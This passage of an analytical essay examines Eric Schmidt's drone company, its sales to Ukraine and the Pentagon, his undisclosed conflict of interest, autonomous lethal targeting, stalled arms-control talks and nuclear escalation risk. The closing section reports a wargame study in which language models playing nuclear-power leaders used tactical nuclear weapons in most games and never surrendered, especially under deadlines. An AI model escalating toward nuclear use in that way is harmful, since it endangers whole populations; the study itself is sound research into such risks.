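On 3 July 2025, in Denmark, Schmidt and Ukraine's defence minister signed a memorandum on a long-term partnership, with Zelensky present. Swift Beat would supply Ukraine as a priority and at cost, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). The company promised hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, mainly interceptors but also reconnaissance quadcopters and medium-sized attack drones. The two sides also planned to develop interceptors for use against cruise and ballistic missiles.

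Zelensky called the deal "a very serious contract" but also said that several companies would take part (President of Ukraine, *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC*, 2025). It is therefore unclear how many of the promised drones Schmidt's company was supposed to build itself.

Deliveries appear to have fallen short. In April 2026 a source close to the company told Rozouvan that Ukraine had received tens of thousands of first-version Bumblebees, without specifying over what period. Hornets and Merops would add to that, but probably not enough to make up the shortfall. The early-2025 pamphlet gave more than 6,000 Hornets a month as a future production rate. Even if the company had reached 6,000 a month immediately after the signing, it would have made only 36,000 by the end of the year.

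### Sales to the United States

Perennial's American business grew quickly after drones crossed into Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025. The US Army bought an initial 50 Merops systems for Europe, then obtained about $6 million worth of equipment, including all three drones, within 48 hours of a demonstration. It ordered far more at the start of the war with Iran. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in April 2026 that the Army had bought 13,000 Merops within about eight days. At $15,000 each, that comes to $195 million.

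Under a contract awarded in May, the Pentagon can spend up to $500 million with Perennial over three years, but it doesn't have to. Roaten (2026) reported in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* that it had not placed any orders by 8 July. The Bumblebee tests at Fort Benning came under a separate $5.2 million contract. The 2nd Marine Division also finished several days of training and demonstrations with the company's drones in the summer, according to Singsit (2026) in *US Marines test Perennial Autonomy drones for recon and attack*.

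Perennial also did well in Drone Dominance, a competition through which the Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion on cheap attack drones. Reports differ about who won the second phase because it had two tests. Neros, a startup founded by drone racers, came first in confined spaces and third in long-range "deep-strike" attacks, where Perennial came first. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). The month before the results, most of the competing startups had failed to meet a ban on Chinese-made parts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, so the winners may have had fewer serious rivals than the size of the contest suggests.

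An Army plant in Oklahoma is to supply warheads for Perennial's drones, according to an October report. European demand is also growing. Lithuania bought 48 Merops in April without competitive bidding, and a Munich company, Twentyfour Industries, is to build them in Germany.

### The conflict of interest

Schmidt's failure to mention his drone company is hardest to defend in his January 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay. In it, he warned that most Western weapons had fared badly against Russian jamming, and his company, White Stork, was developing a drone to solve that problem. The author note named no drone company. Forbes had reported the project's existence earlier that month, so a well-informed reader could have known about it, but Forbes revealed the name White Stork only about a day after the essay appeared.

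Forbes also criticised him for not disclosing White Stork in his July 2023 *Wall Street Journal* piece. That complaint is weaker, because he did not formally establish the venture until August. The disclosure in his August 2024 essay with Milley mentioned only his investments, although Ukrainian forces had by then been firing his interceptors for two months.

In May 2025, while discussing sea drones at the Milken Institute, Schmidt said, "I don't run a company in this space." That was probably true if he meant sea drones, since all of his company's known products fly. But two months later he signed the memorandum with Ukraine as chief executive of a company that made aerial drones. A listener who didn't know about the company could easily have concluded that he had no stake in drones at all.

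He has been more open since the signing, although he declined several requests for comment from the New York Times later that year. The at-cost terms suggest that he isn't trying to make money from Ukraine directly. But his company's engineers get to log data from combat flights, hear from pilots what fails and send out new software. The Pentagon then buys the drones as "operationally proven systems". Selling to Ukraine at cost can therefore still be good business if it helps the company win American orders.

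Schmidt's financial interest can't fully explain his views. He was praising Ukraine's use of technology in 2022, before the company existed. He has also admitted that AI targeting was not enough, which is awkward for a manufacturer of AI-guided drones. His warning about jet-powered Shaheds could help sell a faster interceptor than Merops, but Watling's assessment supports the warning.

Schmidt's drone work gives him valuable access to the front, but that access has its own bias because his team works with some of Ukraine's best-run units. Khartia, for instance, uses statistics on Russian movements to time its drone flights. His observations of such units may be a poor guide to what an average brigade can do.

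He may also have used his own product as evidence without readers realising it. As an example of the new warfare, his August 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay describes watching drone crews destroy a lone Russian van. According to the New York Times, he watched from Kyiv that summer as a Khartia team flew a Bumblebee, a drone he sells, into a Russian military van roughly 300 miles away. The two accounts may describe the same strike.

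The harshest criticism comes from Russia, where Dmitry Kuzyakin (2026) accused Schmidt of testing banned AI for killing people near the front. He made the accusation in *IPO на крови* ("IPO on Blood"), an opinion piece in the newspaper Izvestia. Kuzyakin is the chief designer at a Russian drone manufacturer that took apart a captured Bumblebee in 2025 and published a report on it, so he knows the technology, but he also builds drones for the Russian side. No international convention bans AI-guided weapons of this kind, and Bumblebee's operators choose its targets. His suggestion that Schmidt's company benefits from testing its weapons in the war is better supported.

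## Automated killing decisions and the risk of escalation

Suppose jamming cuts a drone's radio link three seconds before it hits a truck. With a human in the loop, a pilot has already picked the truck and approved the strike. Terminal guidance can complete the attack, and the pilot loses only the chance to call it off. With a human on the loop, software picks the truck, and a supervisor, perhaps responsible for dozens of drones, can intervene but doesn't have to approve the strike. Once the link fails, the supervisor can no longer stop the drone from attacking a target that no person chose.

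Schmidt has moved towards accepting looser human control of lethal weapons. In TIME in 2023, he and Roper wrote that lethal drones must be "locatable, limited in autonomous duration, and guided by humans". They contrasted these with landmines, which go on killing civilians, and thought software could enforce all three conditions. In August 2024 Milley and Schmidt wrote that the United States must keep its military AI under human command. That December he was still calling for "meaningful human control" in a PBS interview, according to Benzinga's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Sees AI Drones As The Future Of Warfare*. But in June 2026 he told Gardels that people would supervise, audit and intervene "when something looks wrong", without necessarily authorising each shot.

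These positions are compatible only if "guided by humans" can mean setting a drone's area, type of target and time limit. If it means choosing what to hit, Schmidt has dropped the condition. Jamming also makes the "locatable" condition hard to meet, because a drone that has lost its link can't report its position. The time limit is the most useful of the three conditions. A limit of ten seconds would allow the attack on the truck but rule out a drone that hunts by itself for an hour. Schmidt and Roper didn't propose a specific limit.

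Schmidt plays down automated killing decisions by calling them "the algorithmic form" of ordinary military delegation. But unlike a sergeant with delegated authority, targeting software can't question an order or be punished by a court for a massacre. Responsibility therefore has to fall on the supervisor or commander, who may not have known about the particular strike.

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee much judgement. Milley and Schmidt cite a report that Israeli personnel spent just 20 seconds authorising each attack on suspected militants in Gaza identified by an AI program called Lavender. Approval given that quickly, and without independent information, may be little more than a formality.

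### The asymmetry of restraint

Schmidt attributes this shift to what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint", the pressure on a side that requires human approval when its enemy does not. Jamming will cut the links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish an attack alone will then be more useful than one that can't. The side that permits this will gain an advantage, or at least appear to, and the cautious side's soldiers will die. In his view, democracies can't resist this pressure for long. He presents this as a warning but clearly expects it to happen.

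Links do often fail, as Jajcay's team found. But fibre-optic drones keep a pilot in control despite jamming, and Schmidt wrote in his 2025 Foreign Affairs essay that their pilots emit no radio signal for the enemy to trace. These drones can't replace every radio-controlled one, because they are slow and their cables limit their range to 25 miles at most. Schmidt also told the Milken Institute audience that several companies had built radio networks that work through Russian jamming. An army that wants to keep its pilots in control therefore has alternatives to automation.

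Schmidt is right that it is better for a drone to finish an attack alone if it loses its link after the pilot has chosen a target. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reported that AI had raised the accuracy of Ukrainian FPV drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, although he gave no source for the figures. One Ukrainian pilot he quoted accepted AI help with targeting, but only after a person had identified the threat. Another opposed fully autonomous targeting. Terminal guidance gives armies much of the benefit of AI while leaving the choice of target to the pilot.

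The argument is much weaker if the link fails before anyone has chosen a target. In his 2025 essay, Schmidt writes that algorithms are poor at identifying scattered infantry, particularly in dense forest, and that more than 75 per cent of Ukrainian drones now target infantry. The software is therefore bad at the most common job. Vehicles are also difficult to identify because crews keep altering them with extra armour and camouflage. Schmidt told the Milken audience that drones seeking targets by AI alone had not been good enough. Wasting an FPV drone is much less serious than killing civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake.

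Autonomous targeting is easier against things that don't move. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen its final target without an operator, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. It was one of a group of about six drones that carried cameras but had no antennas to contact a pilot. An operator apparently programmed each drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, where its software looked for objects it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. The account comes entirely from the Ukrainian side, but reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and the small Nvidia computers inside them.

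This attack shows that Russia is willing to remove the pilot, but not that it gained anything by doing so. An ordinary long-range drone can also hit a fixed petrol station. Recognising propane tanks makes the hit more damaging, but that advantage is far smaller than the one Schmidt describes, which would make the cautious side lose the war.

Ukraine's own record also complicates Schmidt's story, because the pressure to automate killing decisions was not irresistible there. An autonomous Ukrainian drone strike killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck about two years before it became public in June 2026, according to Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*. The manufacturer that supplied the technology said the strike was a test and that Ukraine never rolled the technology out more widely (Lrytas, *Lūžio taškas karyboje*, 2026). A democracy fighting for its survival therefore used the technology successfully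 at least once but didn't adopt it at scale, though technical limits may explain that better than moral restraint does.

The use of autonomous drones may be growing. Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested them around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) called for limits on such weapons. An introduction published with it describes a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports by sending around 1,000 autonomous drones a night, which Ukraine had not carried out by late August. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) also feared that battlefield incentives would push human targeting aside completely. Schmidt's argument requires only that generals perceive an advantage, so they could act before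 anyone shows that the advantage is real.

### Poison gas

Schmidt uses the First World War to argue that democracies can't hold back for long. Countries had agreed beforehand not to use poison gas, he says, but once one side used it, the other felt compelled to do the same. His account is broadly accurate. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used gas at Loos five months later.

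Schmidt leaves out the Second World War, when the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but broadly refrained from using it on the battlefield, even when they were losing. (Japan did use gas weapons in China, and Nazi Germany murdered people in gas chambers.) The restraint in Europe lasted because each side feared retaliation in kind and gas offered little advantage against troops who had masks. Schmidt's analogy therefore shows only that restraint can collapse.

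Autonomous drones are probably harder to restrain than gas because their use is harder to prove, a reason Schmidt doesn't give. Gas leaves unmistakable evidence, but a crater doesn't show whether a person approved the strike. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could reach a conclusion because the drones had no antennas and the computer in one was unencrypted. If the same software had run on a drone with a working radio, Russia could have said that a pilot chose the target, and Ukraine would have struggled to prove otherwise.

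### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, that nobody may be accountable when it kills the wrong one, and that governments need to act before these weapons become too common to control. They can also use Schmidt's own argument that restraint is dangerous because the enemy may not share it. That is a reason for one side not to give up autonomous weapons alone, and the obvious remedy is a rule that binds both sides.

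It is difficult to get the countries that build autonomous weapons to agree on rules for them. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, brought a proposal to a November 2026 conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They wanted to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, without deciding its content or legal status.

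That work is to run until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, but campaigners said the mandate had been watered down. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that countries had not agreed to start negotiations immediately (ICRC (2026)). Its president told the UN Security Council a few days later that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

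Milley and Schmidt had suggested another approach in 2024. They said the United States should impose strict controls on its own military AI, press other countries to do the same, and use economic restrictions to limit access for those that refuse. The Zaporizhzhia drones show how hard it would be to limit access. Their Nvidia computers cost a few hundred dollars each, and Kirichenko reports that Ukrainians can add AI targeting to a drone for about $25. Sales of small computers with thousands of civilian uses are much harder to restrict than sales of fighter jets.

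A rule narrower than a ban might have a better chance of success. Interceptors that chase Shaheds have little time to wait for approval, and their targets are uncrewed. Governments could let these interceptors act autonomously and still require a person to choose any target that is likely to contain people. This rule would be as hard to verify as a ban, but armies would give up less by obeying it.

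### Deterrence with a million drones

Schmidt has also suggested that automation could prevent wars. At the Milken Institute he asked his interviewer to imagine that they were enemies with a million drones each. No human could plan an attack or a defence on that scale, so both sides would depend on AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. Schmidt thought the outcome would be so unpredictable that both sides would be too scared to fight. He admitted that this "may be naive".

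Nuclear deterrence works because a leader who attacks can be nearly certain of a catastrophe in return. An unpredictable war leaves room for optimism, and leaders who start wars are often optimistic. In *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Gardels recalls that the conventional odds in 2022 favoured a quick Russian conquest of Ukraine. He argues that countries will become insecure if they think a rival is adapting faster, and may start an arms race or even attack before it is too late.

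A few minutes after describing his imaginary standoff, Schmidt quoted a senior Pentagon official who worried about the "mass problem", in which there would be so much weaponry overhead that it would be "sort of destabilizing in terms of deterrence". Schmidt didn't try to reconcile this with his own suggestion.

The risk of surprise attacks is one reason to agree with the official. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to airfields around Russia and launched them at parked aircraft. Kirichenko says the operation damaged 34 per cent of Russia's long-range bombers. If two countries each kept a million drones in warehouses, whichever struck first might destroy many of the other's drones before they took off. Both would have a reason to attack first in a crisis. Schmidt's idea would work better if each side could hide enough drones to survive such an attack, because neither could then hope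 for an easy victory.

In their 2023 essay, Schmidt and Roper asked how anyone could communicate mutually assured destruction, or check stockpiles, when the weapon consisted of "millions of connected numbers we call AI". An inspector could count the drones in a warehouse but not tell from the count how well they could coordinate an attack. With software updates as frequent as Ukraine's, even an accurate assessment could be out of date within a week. Schmidt treated this ignorance as a danger in 2023 but as a possible source of peace in 2025. The earlier view is more convincing, because a threat deters only if the enemy knows about it and believes it.

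### Nuclear weapons

Schmidt makes a firm exception to automation for nuclear weapons, telling Gardels that humans must always stay in the loop. A mistake could end civilisation, and he thinks the case for AI-driven speed is weaker here than anywhere else. His main fear is a machine that works "exactly as designed, with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it". He already had this concern in 2023, when he and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, went to Beijing to urge Xi Jinping to reach an agreement with the United States on AI's role in nuclear decisions.

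His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow in September 1983. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The rules required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had caused the false alarm.

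Schmidt says that passing on the warning would "almost certainly" have triggered a retaliatory launch. That is too strong, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they could have had the same doubts. The case does support Schmidt's broader point that people can question a warning using knowledge the system lacks. But Petrov's judgement mattered as well as his presence, since an officer who followed the rules would have passed on the false alarm, just as an automatic system would have.

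Schmidt also worries that AI will get better at finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. Countries rely on these weapons surviving a first strike so they can retaliate, and he says that if an enemy can find them, the basis of nuclear deterrence "disintegrates". He gave Gardels no evidence of how close AI is to doing this. An attacker would also have to find and destroy nearly all of the submarines at about the same time, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Better detection could make governments nervous long before it made a successful first strike possible.

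This fear weakens his case that speed matters little in nuclear decisions. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait and check whether a warning is real, because it can retaliate later. If it thinks the enemy has found the submarines, it may feel it has to launch within minutes or lose them. The asymmetry of restraint would then apply to nuclear weapons too, and the pressure to automate would be greatest when a false alarm was most dangerous. Schmidt wants the United States, China and Russia to discuss these problems now, as the nuclear powers discussed limits on testing and delivery systems during the Cold War.

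Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI might behave in such a crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model announced its intentions and chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model ever conceded or surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

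The experiment supports Schmidt's view that such models should not control nuclear weapons, and the effect of deadlines is worrying because a real leader might have only minutes. But the models had only the information the game provided, nobody was at risk, and newer models may behave differently. Payne tested how far the models would escalate against a real opponent in the game. He did not test the danger Schmidt emphasises most, which is that a model might misjudge whether there is an attack at all, the decision Petrov faced.
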